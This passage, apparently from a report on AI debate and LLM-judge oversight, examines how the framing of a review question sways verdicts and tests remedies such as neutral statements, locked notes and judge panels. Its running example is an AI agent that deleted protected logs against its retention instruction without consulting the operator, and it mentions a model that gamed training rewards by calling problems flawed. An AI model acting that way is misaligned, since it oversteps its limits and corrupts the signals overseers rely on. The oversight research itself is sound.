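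Changing the wording can also reverse the meaning of an answer. In *To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026), two models discussed climate change for 20 rounds, without a judge, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 6. The statement named human activity as the primary cause in half the debates and natural processes in the other half. To correct for this reversal, the researchers subtracted the second set of ratings from 6, so that a high number always meant support for human causation. They crossed the wording with the assigned position, the pairing of models and an instruction to manipulate, and ran ten new debates in each of the 48 cells.

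The log-file test needs the same care, because answering "yes" favours the agent under only one of the questions. Asking for "pass" or "flag", whichever question is used, avoids the problem.

### How much the verdict changes by chance

A judge may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, which can be measured by repeating each prompt exactly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* did this on a larger scale than its small test of prompt wording. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small and now old OpenAI models, each compared two good answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question went against the judge's majority verdict for that question. Most questions were more stable than that, but each judge had eight questions on which more than 20% of its verdicts went against the majority.

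Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model's output nearly deterministic, reduced the average to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 about 87% of the time, and 11 verdicts were needed for their majority to match it 95% of the time. Repeating the question makes it easier to identify the judge's usual verdict, but can't correct bias caused by the question's wording.

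The repeats in this study were not quite identical because the order of the two answers was random, so position bias may account for some of the 13.6%. The paper also describes answer A as the one shown first, which is hard to reconcile with a random order. A framing test should keep the order fixed across repeats.

The comparison with chance is easy to get wrong. If a judge gives its usual verdict on a case with probability $c$, two identical runs will disagree with probability

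$$2c(1-c).$$

A judge that gives its usual verdict 90% of the time will therefore disagree with itself in 18% of pairs of runs, not 10%. Suttle and Lillis measured $c$ by asking their judges to decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments. They concluded that in almost all set-ups, reversing the order changed far more verdicts than chance did. The table compares the changes they observed with the disagreement implied by their consistency figures. The implied disagreement is a range because the same average $c$ could come from a little randomness in every case or a lot in a few.

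| Judge | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 28–40% |
| Magistral Small | 38% | 29–41% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 12–21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 3–6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11% | 8–15% |

Order clearly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts, but chance could explain all the changes in those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Magistral. The comparison is rough because a judge may be more or less consistent once it has arguments to read. Repeating the full prompts would have given a better baseline.

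The test should include borderline cases, because a judge is unlikely to change its mind about an obvious one. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that changing the amount of detail in the prompt switched 2.5% of verdicts overall but 17.5% on ambiguous items. Accuracy on the ambiguous items moved by only about two points, so most of the switches must have cancelled out. Framing effects could cancel out in the same way, so an average effect of zero might mean that the framing never mattered, or that it helped X in some cases and hurt it in others. The overseer has to look at the cases separately to tell which.

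People are harder to test because they may remember the case. Feng and colleagues measured human consistency by giving the two orders of each comparison to different people, and 33% of the verdicts on hard comparisons were inconsistent. That figure includes ordinary disagreement between people as well as chance and position bias. The simplest design for human judges is to assign each person at random to one of the four cells and compare the groups.

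A framing effect close to zero needs a further check, because a judge that guesses will show no effect either. In Suttle and Lillis's study, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning looked like one of the most independent judges because it hardly favoured the stronger advocate, but its verdicts changed with the order more often than coin flips would have. Usami and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B, under a strict prompt, never preferred one of two identical answers in 102 attempts, but it picked the better of two different answers only 59% of the time, compared with 82% under a neutral prompt. An overseer can check for both problems by changing a fact that ought to matter, such as adding a message in which the operator allows the agent to delete the logs. If the judge still flags the run as often as before, the lack of a framing effect is not evidence that its verdicts are sound.

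### What the judge believed beforehand

A judge's prior belief can decide the case whatever the debaters say. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of short claims from 1 to 7. In one example, "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1, and the same sentence with "cannot" scored 6. Neither sentence contains an argument, and human raters gave both a 1. Across categories of claims, the average gap between a false or harmful claim and its denial reached 3.4 points.

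The researchers also had seven models score debates in which the two speeches had the same structure and differed only in position. The speaker on the true side scored 2.2 points higher with Gemma-2-9B as the judge and 0.4 points higher with OLMo-3-7B. The researchers swapped the speakers' positions to rule out an order effect.

The models may have been right to rate true claims higher, since true claims could be more persuasive. Zahraei and colleagues tested this by training OLMo-3-7B on 1,002 documents praising an invented person, Soriel Anvik. Its rating of the sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart" then rose from 1 to 6, while its rating of a strong argument against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. The average shifts were much smaller, at a little over one point in most conditions. The experiment shows that what a model has learned about a subject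 changes how it rates arguments about it. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because the model couldn't know the documents were false. But some of the prompts had told the models to judge only the rhetoric, and they didn't.

None of the four prompts tested removed the bias, and telling a model to set its own views aside made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions. An overseer therefore can't assume that an instruction has removed the effect of prior belief, and needs to measure that effect.

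To test whether a verdict depends on the framing, researchers can ask the judge for a verdict on the evidence before it reads any speeches. Carro and colleagues did this and found that GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% before the debates to 90% after them, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. The final figures alone would have shown that GPT-5.2 was the better judge, but not that the debates might have made Claude worse.

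With an AI judge, the earlier verdict should come from a separate run, because keeping it in the conversation would distort the result the overseer is trying to measure. Suttle and Lillis gave each judge an argument against its first verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger thinking budget changed sides in 11% of trials when it read the case afresh, but in 55% when the prompt also contained its first answer. For GPT-5.1 with low reasoning, including the first answer lowered the rate from 19% to 6%.

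The overseer should collect these early verdicts under both questions. To use invented numbers for the log-file case, suppose that before any speeches the judge passes the run 66% of the time under the space question and 48% under the records question. The average of 57% measures the judge's prior leaning, and the gap of 18 points measures how much the choice of question alone changes its verdicts. If the gap is 12 points after the debate, the debaters have removed a third of the framing's effect. This comparison would directly test the hope that an opponent will correct a bad framing.

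### Signs in a single live case

An overseer reviewing one real decision may not have time to run hundreds of debates, and a human judge can't forget the first question and start again. The judge's written reasons can still provide some evidence of whether the framing affected the verdict.

One check is to have someone who has read only the evidence write down what the judge needs to decide. For the log files, this person would see the command history, the instructions and the disk readings, but neither side's speeches nor the question on the form. They might write, "Was the agent allowed to delete these files, and did it have another way to finish the job?" The overseer then compares this with the question the judge answered in its reasons. If the judge considered only whether the disk was full enough to require a deletion, it adopted the defender's question and left out whether the agent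 was allowed to delete the files. This is a warning sign, though the independent writer may have missed something that the debate brought out. Having two or three people write the question separately would show how much reasonable people differ.

A second check is to count how often each side's terms and issues appear in the judge's reasons. Oldfather, Bockhorst and Dimmer did similar work on court opinions in *Triangulating Judicial Responsiveness*, which tested automated ways of measuring how far opinions respond to the parties' briefs. One method compared the language of the documents and another compared the cases they cited (Marquette Law School, *Do Briefs Matter?*, 2010). On 30 appeals, the automated results correlated with a manual analysis. Wedeking (2010) instead classified the issue frames in the parties' briefs for 110 prominent Supreme Court cases.

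Counting issues is more informative than counting words, but the overseer also has to note what role each issue plays. A simple count would give the same score to "The agent needed the space, although it should have respected the ninety-day instruction" and "The agent broke the ninety-day instruction, although it needed the space," because both mention the same two issues. But the first judge bases the verdict on the need for space and treats the instruction as a qualification, while the second does the reverse.

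Shared wording doesn't prove that a debater influenced the judge, just as it doesn't prove that a brief influenced a Supreme Court opinion. The judge and the debater may both have taken a phrase such as "disk pressure" from the server's warning. *The Influence of Unique Information in Briefs* addresses this problem by measuring how much of the information in each of more than 12,000 Supreme Court briefs also appears in other briefs and in the lower courts' opinions. An overseer can likewise ignore any term that appears in the evidence or in both sides' speeches. Even then, the judge may have copied the remaining phrases from the winner after reaching its verdict, or the judge and the debater may write alike because they are models from the same family.

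The reasons a judge gives may not describe how it reached its verdict, either. Suttle and Lillis noticed that some of their judges occasionally argued for one party and then named the other as the winner. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which two AI judges that could run their own checks both confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to a new system. One of them had also read a false note from an earlier screening. It deferred to the supposed expert and failed the run, while the other gave the run a score of 0.99. The note was an earlier opinion, not a framing, but the case shows that a judge can get every fact right and still reach its verdict because of something it read beforehand, which checking the facts in its reasons would not have revealed.

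These signs are most useful for deciding which cases need a closer look. If the judge is an AI model, the overseer can rerun such a case several times with the other side's question and compare the results with repeated runs using the original question.

### When the two questions are not equivalent

When two questions are equivalent, a framing effect beyond chance normally means that the judge is inconsistent. Such an effect on the space and records questions shows framing capture, but it doesn't show which verdict is wrong.

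Verdicts should depend to some extent on the parties, because, as Suttle and Lillis point out, a judge has to be open to persuasion without simply siding with the better advocate. They had two copies of the same model argue against each other and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin, so the judges were responding at least partly to the substance of the arguments.

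If a test shows that the verdict depends on the framing, the first step is to check whether a rule, such as a company policy, determines which question to ask. If so, the framing effect shows how often the judge would have reached a different verdict under the other question than under the right one. If there is no such rule, the size of the effect shows how much the verdicts depend on a choice that nobody has justified. The overseer then has to make that choice, and running more debates won't settle it.

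The judge may also have taken the question at the top of the page as an instruction. A judge told to decide whether the need for space justified the deletion could reasonably infer that the overseer had already ruled the other issues less important. To test this, the overseer can rerun the cells with each question attributed to the side that wrote it, for example by introducing the space question as the defender's view of the case. If the framing effect disappears, the judge was probably deferring to what it took to be the overseer's wishes, and the solution would be to write clearer instructions. It is more worrying if the effect remains, because the judge is then following a question even though it has been told that an interested party wrote it.

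It also helps to ask the judge for an answer to the question and a separate verdict on the run. If the judge answers correctly under both framings but its verdict changes, the problem is in how it gets from the answer to the verdict.

### A slant that both sides share

The two-by-two test compares the parties' questions with each other, so it can't detect an assumption that both contain. Let $m$ be X's win rate under a fair question, $s$ the change caused by the shared assumption, and $f_X$ and $f_Y$ the changes caused by the rest of each side's wording. Averaged over both speaking orders, the framing effect is

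$$(m+s+f_X)-(m+s+f_Y)=f_X-f_Y.$$

The shared slant $s$ cancels out, however large it is. In the log-file case, both sides might assume that the agent had to act alone, so neither would ask whether it should have contacted the operator, who could have freed some space or extended the deadline. The judge might give the same verdict under both questions and still be wrong because of this omission.

This is more likely when both debaters are copies of one model. In Siahkamari and colleagues' climate debates, pairs of GPT-6 Luna models began 1.47 points apart on average and ended 0.21 points apart, even though one of them often had instructions to defend a particular position. Pairs that combined Luna with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite moved further apart. The Luna pairs moved towards the scientific consensus, but two copies could also converge on a shared mistake. Carro and colleagues worried that their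 debaters might defend the same position in different words, so they required each one to keep to a consistent line of argument. That rule helps keep the debaters' answers distinct, but both can still accept the question as worded.

Adding a third question to the test, such as the independent statement written from the evidence alone, can expose some slants that both parties' questions share. Suppose X wins 63% of debates under its own question, 51% under Y's and 35% under the independent one, again averaging over both orders. The original test would show only the 12-point framing effect, not the larger gap between the parties' questions and the third. The independent question isn't necessarily fair, because its author could share the debaters' assumption, especially if the author is another copy of the same model.

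## Procedures that reduce the influence of the first framing

If a test shows that a judge's verdict depends on how the question is framed, an overseer can change who writes the question, what the debaters may say about it, how the judge reaches a verdict, or how many judges there are. Changes made before or during the argument address the question itself, but little direct evidence supports them. Researchers have mostly tested later changes, which try to make the judge less sensitive to labels, wording or position.

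### A neutral description of the dispute

Spottswood proposed in 2015 that American trials should begin with a neutral "statement of the dispute" instead of an opening statement from each side. The lawyers would explain their views of the case to a neutral person, who would then tell the judge or jury which facts the sides agree on and which they dispute. The presiding judge could do this in a jury trial, but a trial without a jury would use someone who isn't deciding the case, such as a magistrate judge or an outside lawyer whom both parties pay.

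The neutral person would also set the order of witnesses, putting neutral ones before strongly partisan ones. The parties could agree on a different order, and either could challenge the neutral person's order by showing that it was an abuse of discretion and gave the opponent a significant advantage. Lawyers would still question their own witnesses and cross-examine the other side's.

Spottswood considers some simpler remedies and rejects them. Giving one side the first word and the other the last would be fair only if primacy and recency effects were equally strong, and their strength varies with the procedure. If the burden of proof were raised for whoever speaks first, nobody could tell whether the adjustment was too large or too small, because nobody knows what happened in each case. Abolishing openings would give the advantage to the first persuasive witness, as happened in Pyszczynski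 and Wrightsman's experiment when both openings were brief.

Defining a neutral statement is harder. Spottswood has the parties negotiate a joint account, and the judge settles any remaining disagreements over wording. That should catch loaded verbs and missing facts, since one side or the other has a reason to object to them. But in the log-file case the two sides disagree about the question itself, and a neutral statement would have to report that disagreement without resolving it. The statement wouldn't have to give each side an even chance of winning, because a fair description of a one-sided case will favour one side.

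Two sides who negotiate a statement can't catch an assumption they share, and a neutral person who writes it may already have absorbed one side's account. Spottswood raises the second worry about criminal courts in continental Europe, where the judge reads the prosecutor's file before hearing any witnesses and might then look for evidence that confirms the prosecutor's framing. An overseer could have two people write the statement separately, each starting with a different side's account, and run the judge several times on each version. If the verdicts on the two versions differ by more than chance, at least one of the statements isn't neutral.

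The evidence for the proposal is indirect. Pyszczynski and Wrightsman compared partisan openings with each other and did not test a neutral one. Spottswood also cites a 1972 experiment in which adversarial presentation counteracted a decision-maker's existing bias but a judge-led inquiry did not, which is a reason to keep the lawyers' questioning. Spottswood suggests trying the procedure in a few federal district courts and measuring outcomes, costs and litigants' satisfaction. Costs could rise if lawyers object to every draft to run up their opponents' bills, or if someone has to review the neutral person's work for favouritism. With an AI judge, the procedure may add no more than one short document per case.

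### Summaries that both parties confirm

A commercial service already does something similar. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private dispute resolution, offers an AI system that prepares cases for a human arbitrator. It handles two-party commercial and construction disputes that rest on documents alone, and both parties have to agree to use it. According to AAA's *AI Arbitrator*, a case goes through these steps:

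1. Each party submits its claims and arguments, along with its evidence and legal authorities.
2. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or edit the summaries.
3. The AI writes summaries of the case, the parties' positions and the key issues, with a timeline. The parties can comment on these for the arbitrator.
4. The AI prepares summaries of the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, and then analyses those issues.
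5. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues.

The second step protects a party from a summary that misstates its case. The third matters more for framing because a party that thinks the AI has picked the wrong issues can say so before the arbitrator decides. But the parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't object to a slant introduced in either. AAA reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. These figures don't show whether the parties' comments ever change an award.

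Asking each side to confirm a summary of its own claims is a fairly weak check, because it leaves the heading unchecked. The agent's defender could truthfully confirm "The agent needed disk space" and its accuser "The agent deleted files that its instructions protected", even if the heading above both summaries still asked whether the agent needed disk space. An overseer who uses this procedure should ask each side to confirm the heading too.

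### Simultaneous openings

Each side can also describe the case before seeing the other's description. This would stop the second speaker from drifting towards the first speaker's terms, as defence lawyers drifted towards the prosecutor's number. Making a debater less agreeable may also reduce such drift, but this takes effect only after the debater has read the first framing. Simultaneous openings give the overseer two independent accounts of what the case is about. If the two sides frame the question differently, the overseer learns early that the question is in dispute.

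The disadvantage of simultaneous openings is that neither can answer the other. D'Agostino and Seidmann (2021), in *The Order of Presentation in Trials*, model a trial in which witnesses cannot lie and both sides can call any of them. In the model, a litigant never prefers to present first but may prefer to present second. The model is about strategy rather than first impressions, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence for primacy. It suggests that speaking second has a benefit that simultaneous openings remove, so a protocol that uses them should add at least one round of replies.

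In a simultaneous debate, the judge still has to read one opening before the other, and a question at the top of the page still comes before both. Carro and colleagues ran simultaneous debates in 2026, but their results don't show whether the format reduces framing capture, because the judges always chose between two fixed statements.

### Rival questions and faulty questions

A debater could have the right to propose a rival question, as the opposing party does at the US Supreme Court. The judge would answer both questions before giving a verdict. In an ordinary debate, attacking the question can lower a debater's chances if the judge rejects the attack. But proposing a rival question has no downside if the proposal doesn't count toward the debater's word limit and the judge doesn't hold a rejected one against the debater. The debater should then propose a rival question whenever that question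 would improve its chances, however unlikely the judge is to accept it. Under these rules, the accuser in the log-file case would always propose the records question.

The judge would have more to read, and the debate could turn into an argument about wording. The rival question may be as slanted as the original. Debaters also have no reason to propose a question that would hurt them both. For example, if one has to argue that space justified the deletion and the other that the deadline did, neither has a reason to ask whether the deletion was justified at all.

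When a question is faulty, a debater must be able to win by saying so. Suppose a debater may switch to that answer and then wins only if the judge accepts it. A debater with an otherwise even chance of winning will object to a faulty question if the judge accepts more than half of valid objections. But a debater with a weak case and only a 20% chance of winning will object to a sound question if the judge wrongly accepts more than 20% of such objections. The rule therefore works only if the judge can tell good objections from bad ones. Judges may find this hard, since a model in Kenton and colleagues' training runs learned to earn rewards for wrong answers by declaring the problem flawed.

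The debate experiments by Carro, Kenton, Elasky and their colleagues did not test rival questions or let a debater win by arguing that the question was faulty. The nearest evidence comes from fact-checking. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether AI judges use a verdict that lets them avoid taking a side. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read claims with evidence and could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, the judges still picked a side 21% to 48% of the time, even though the prompt described the conflicting label in detail, told them not to reduce such cases to one side and gave three examples. When the prompt only named the four labels, they picked a side 59% to 64% of the time.

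Some of these verdicts may have been reasonable. In one case, a panel of three older models assessed the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about prolonged N95 use by people with lung disease. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%, and many careful readers would probably agree. Xu acknowledges that nobody has independently validated the dataset's "conflicting" labels.

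When Xu asked about conflicting evidence in a fresh prompt, two of the four judges called the evidence two-sided for about two thirds of the conflicting claims on which they had picked a side, but for less than 12% of the claims on which they had been right to pick one. So it is probably better to ask in a separate prompt, before the judge gives a verdict, whether a question is faulty than to add "faulty" to the list of possible answers.

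A judge can also give such an answer too readily. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested judges on claims backed by several copies of the same news report. Gemini Pro answered "unsure" every time when it had that option and a note on where the reports came from. This could well be the right response to a claim with a single source, but a judge that called every question faulty would be no use to an overseer.

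### Warnings and reasons against

Warning a judge about first impressions is easy. Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* describes a 1968 article by Lawson, who found a study in which such a warning somewhat reduced the primacy effect. Spottswood is less hopeful about appeals for careful thought, citing an experiment in which people showed a primacy effect when a message mattered to them personally and a recency effect when it didn't. Jurors who are told that their task is important may put the extra effort into fitting later evidence to their first opinion. The two findings are compatible because a warning about a particular bias differs from a general appeal for care. Neither has worked reliably with AI judges. GPT models told to be careful still showed order effects, and a warning to ignore earlier scores worked only on some tasks.

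Unlike a warning, the "consider the opposite" technique gives the judge something else to consider, namely how the opposing view could be right. *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar technique on Swedish professional judges and lay judges, who sit in court but aren't lawyers. Participants read about an assault trial in which one witness had recently served two years in prison for weapons offences, then rated how much the conviction damaged his credibility. Before rating, one group had to write down reasons why the conviction would matter and reasons why it would not.

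| Participants | Wrote reasons first | Not relevant | Somewhat relevant | Clearly or strongly relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 professional judges | No | 76% | 20% | 5% |
| 96 professional judges | Yes | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| 201 lay judges | No | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| 171 lay judges | Yes | 61% | 30% | 8% |

Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87% probability that professional judges who wrote reasons gave the conviction less weight than those who didn't, and a 38% probability for lay judges. They call even the first figure weak evidence. Participants chose whether to return the questionnaire, and fewer professional judges returned the version that asked for reasons. The researchers also excluded anyone who was asked for reasons but gave none. Few judges in either group gave the conviction much weight to begin with, so there was little bias for writing reasons to remove.

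A judge who lists reasons for and against the claim that the need for space justified the deletion is still accepting the original framing. The judge should instead list reasons why that might be the wrong question. Nobody asked the Swedish judges to do this.

### Writing down the evidence before choosing

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open-weight models record their evidence before judging which of two summaries of the same document was better. Each model wrote notes on the summaries' accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supporting every note with a quotation or reference, and could not change the notes later. It then scored both summaries using only these notes, and the scores determined the winner.

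In the main tests, one language model wrote both summaries in a pair, which said the same thing in different words. The researchers labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older kind of program. After the judge gave its verdict, they reversed the labels and asked again. Judges that gave a verdict directly changed it 76–85% of the time, depending on the model. Judges that considered the four criteria without locking any notes changed it 76–82% of the time, and judges with locked notes changed it 5–22% of the time.

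Ties may explain part of the improvement. Without labels, judges with locked notes correctly called 82–94% of the pairs equal, and a judge that always answers "tie" never changes its verdict. But judges that used only the criteria also called 71–84% of pairs equal, and they still changed their verdicts about as often as judges that gave a verdict directly. Locking the notes therefore seems to have had an effect beyond increasing ties, although Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Locked notes could help less when an overseer must either pass or flag a run, because the overseer can't call a tie.

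Using criteria without locked notes made judges more susceptible to padding. Adding redundant text to a summary moved verdicts towards it by 4–11 percentage points among judges that answered directly and by 9–14 points among judges that used the criteria without locked notes. With locked notes, verdicts moved by no more than 2 points.

These judges always answered the same question, so the experiment shows resistance to labels and padding but doesn't test resistance to framing. A judge that takes notes after reading the space question might copy out the disk readings and skip the ninety-day instruction, and locking the notes would then preserve the omission. To avoid this, an overseer could show the judge the evidence, lock its notes and only then reveal the question, a procedure Tapwal and colleagues didn't try. It takes several prompts instead of one, and the notes could miss a detail that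 seems trivial until the judge knows the question.

### Having the model reword the question

In the *DeFrame* method, a model first answers the question as written and then rewrites the question in the opposite framing. For example, a statement that men are more rational than women might become one that women are more emotional than men. The model then writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly and consistently, and uses it to revise its first answer.

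Eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered questions about social stereotypes under positive and negative wordings. On average, the method reduced the gap in bias between the two wordings by 92% and overall bias by 93%. Other debiasing prompts also lowered overall bias but often left a gap, so a model can look fair on average while its bias still depends on the wording.

The researchers also added the steps one at a time. The table shows the gap for Llama 3.1 8B in points on the benchmark's bias scale.

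| Steps used | Disability | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Revise the answer | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Also write a guideline | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Also consider the opposite framing | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Considering the opposite framing clearly helped this model with the disability questions but added little for those about gender or race. Most of the improvement on race came from simply revising the answer.

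The stereotype questions also suit the method unusually well. They were deliberately written without the information needed to answer them, so "unknown" was always correct, and a model that only became more cautious would have reduced both its bias and its framing gap. On a separate test of harmful replies, the gap for the same Llama model fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points, a smaller improvement. The full method takes four model calls per question.

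Reversing a question's wording does little to counter issue framing. The reverse of the space question is something like "Was the deletion unjustified despite the need for space?", which still focuses on space. A debater's rival question might work better. The overseer could have the judge answer the space question, read the records question, write a guideline for deciding cases that raise both issues, and then revise its verdict. The results in *DeFrame* don't show whether this would work, because both questions in each pair were always about the same issue.

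### When more judges help

Voting can't remove a slant that the question gives every judge on a panel, just as it can't remove a shared preference for the first speaker. It can even exaggerate the slant. The judge in the log-file example flags the run 30% of the time under the space question and 75% of the time under the records question. A majority of three such judges, voting independently, would flag it 21.6% and 84.4% of the time, which widens the gap from 45 points to almost 63. Mixing different models, which seemed to help some debate panels, wouldn't help if the question sways all of them.

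The overseer could give each version of the question to half of the panel. If the halves disagree, the verdict may depend on which version they were given. Pooling the votes would only average the two slants, so someone still has to decide which version matters.

Discussion between judges can make their verdicts less stable. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four models compare pairs of answers. In the debate version, a judge scored both answers, a critic responded, and the judge could then revise its scores. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree. They measured how often the final verdict stayed the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of the answers, lengthening one of them, or adding a claim that most people preferred one.

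Consistency fell after the first round in every pairing of judge and critic, and later rounds did little to restore it. DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict after a swap 82% of the time when it judged alone, but only 72% after one round with another copy of itself. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. However, their measure counts every changed verdict, and a critic that tries to disagree could make a judge less stable even if the prompt stayed the same. Running identical prompts repeatedly would show how much of the drop was noise.

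In another arrangement, a final judge read several judges' verdicts and either chose one or wrote its own. This was about as consistent as using a single judge, though larger pools of judges did somewhat better when the answers swapped places.

Ma and colleagues also tried adding one debiased member, a model designed so that the order of the answers cannot affect it. The table shows how often verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped, for two sets of answers, MT-Bench and CALM. The ordinary critic was a copy of the judge.

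| Judge | Answers | Judging alone | With an ordinary critic, after three rounds | With the debiased critic, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | MT-Bench | 79.3% | 64.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | CALM | 79.3% | 69.2% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MT-Bench | 81.4% | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | CALM | 82.3% | 69.0% | 78.8% |

The debiased critic was much better than an ordinary one, but the gains over judging alone were small, and Llama did worse with the debiased critic than alone on the CALM answers. Adding the debiased model's verdict to the pool made little difference, and a final judge that had to choose one verdict did not favor the debiased model's.

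A similar panel member for framing would be difficult to build. Engineers can prevent a model from using the position of an answer, but every judge needs some question. The closest equivalent might be a member that is given only the evidence and the choice between pass and flag, but it would have to supply its own question, which could also be slanted.

### The remedies in the log-file case

Suppose the review form asks the space question in one version of the case and the records question in another. The table shows what the judge would probably notice under each remedy.

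| Remedy | If the form asks the space question | If the form asks the records question |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement | The ninety-day instruction, and the fact that the sides disagree about the question | The full disk and the approaching crash, and the same disagreement |
| Confirmed summaries | The accuser's objection, if the accuser may comment on the list of issues | The defender's objection, on the same condition |
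| Simultaneous openings and rival questions | The records question, from the accuser | The space question, from the defender |
| A warning about first impressions | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Reasons for and against | The cache folder, and perhaps the instruction | Possibly the emergency, as an excuse |
| Notes locked before the judge sees the question | The instruction and the file dates | The disk readings |
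| Opposite wording | Another question about space | Another question about records |
| A panel divided between the questions | A split vote, if the question matters | The same split |

The neutral statement is the first remedy that could expose both framings. It might read, "The agent deleted 40 gigabytes of logs when the disk was 97% full. Its instructions told it to keep logs for ninety days. It left a cache folder of similar size in place. The two sides disagree about whether the need for space or the instruction should decide the case." The defender could fairly complain that this leaves out the crash, which was less than an hour away. The accuser could reply that mentioning the crash makes the deletion sound necessary. The statement should probably include the crash, since the judge can't weigh a fact it doesn't know about.

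Without a neutral statement, the next chance to expose either side's framing would have been a rival question, which would have come from the person with the most to gain. Locked notes would help if neither debater objected, for instance because each had been assigned an answer that depended on the form's question.

If both sides assume that the agent had to act alone, their openings, rival questions and confirmed summaries will all leave out the operator. A neutral author, or a judge who took notes before seeing the question, might notice the omission, but only if the evidence showed that the agent could have contacted someone.
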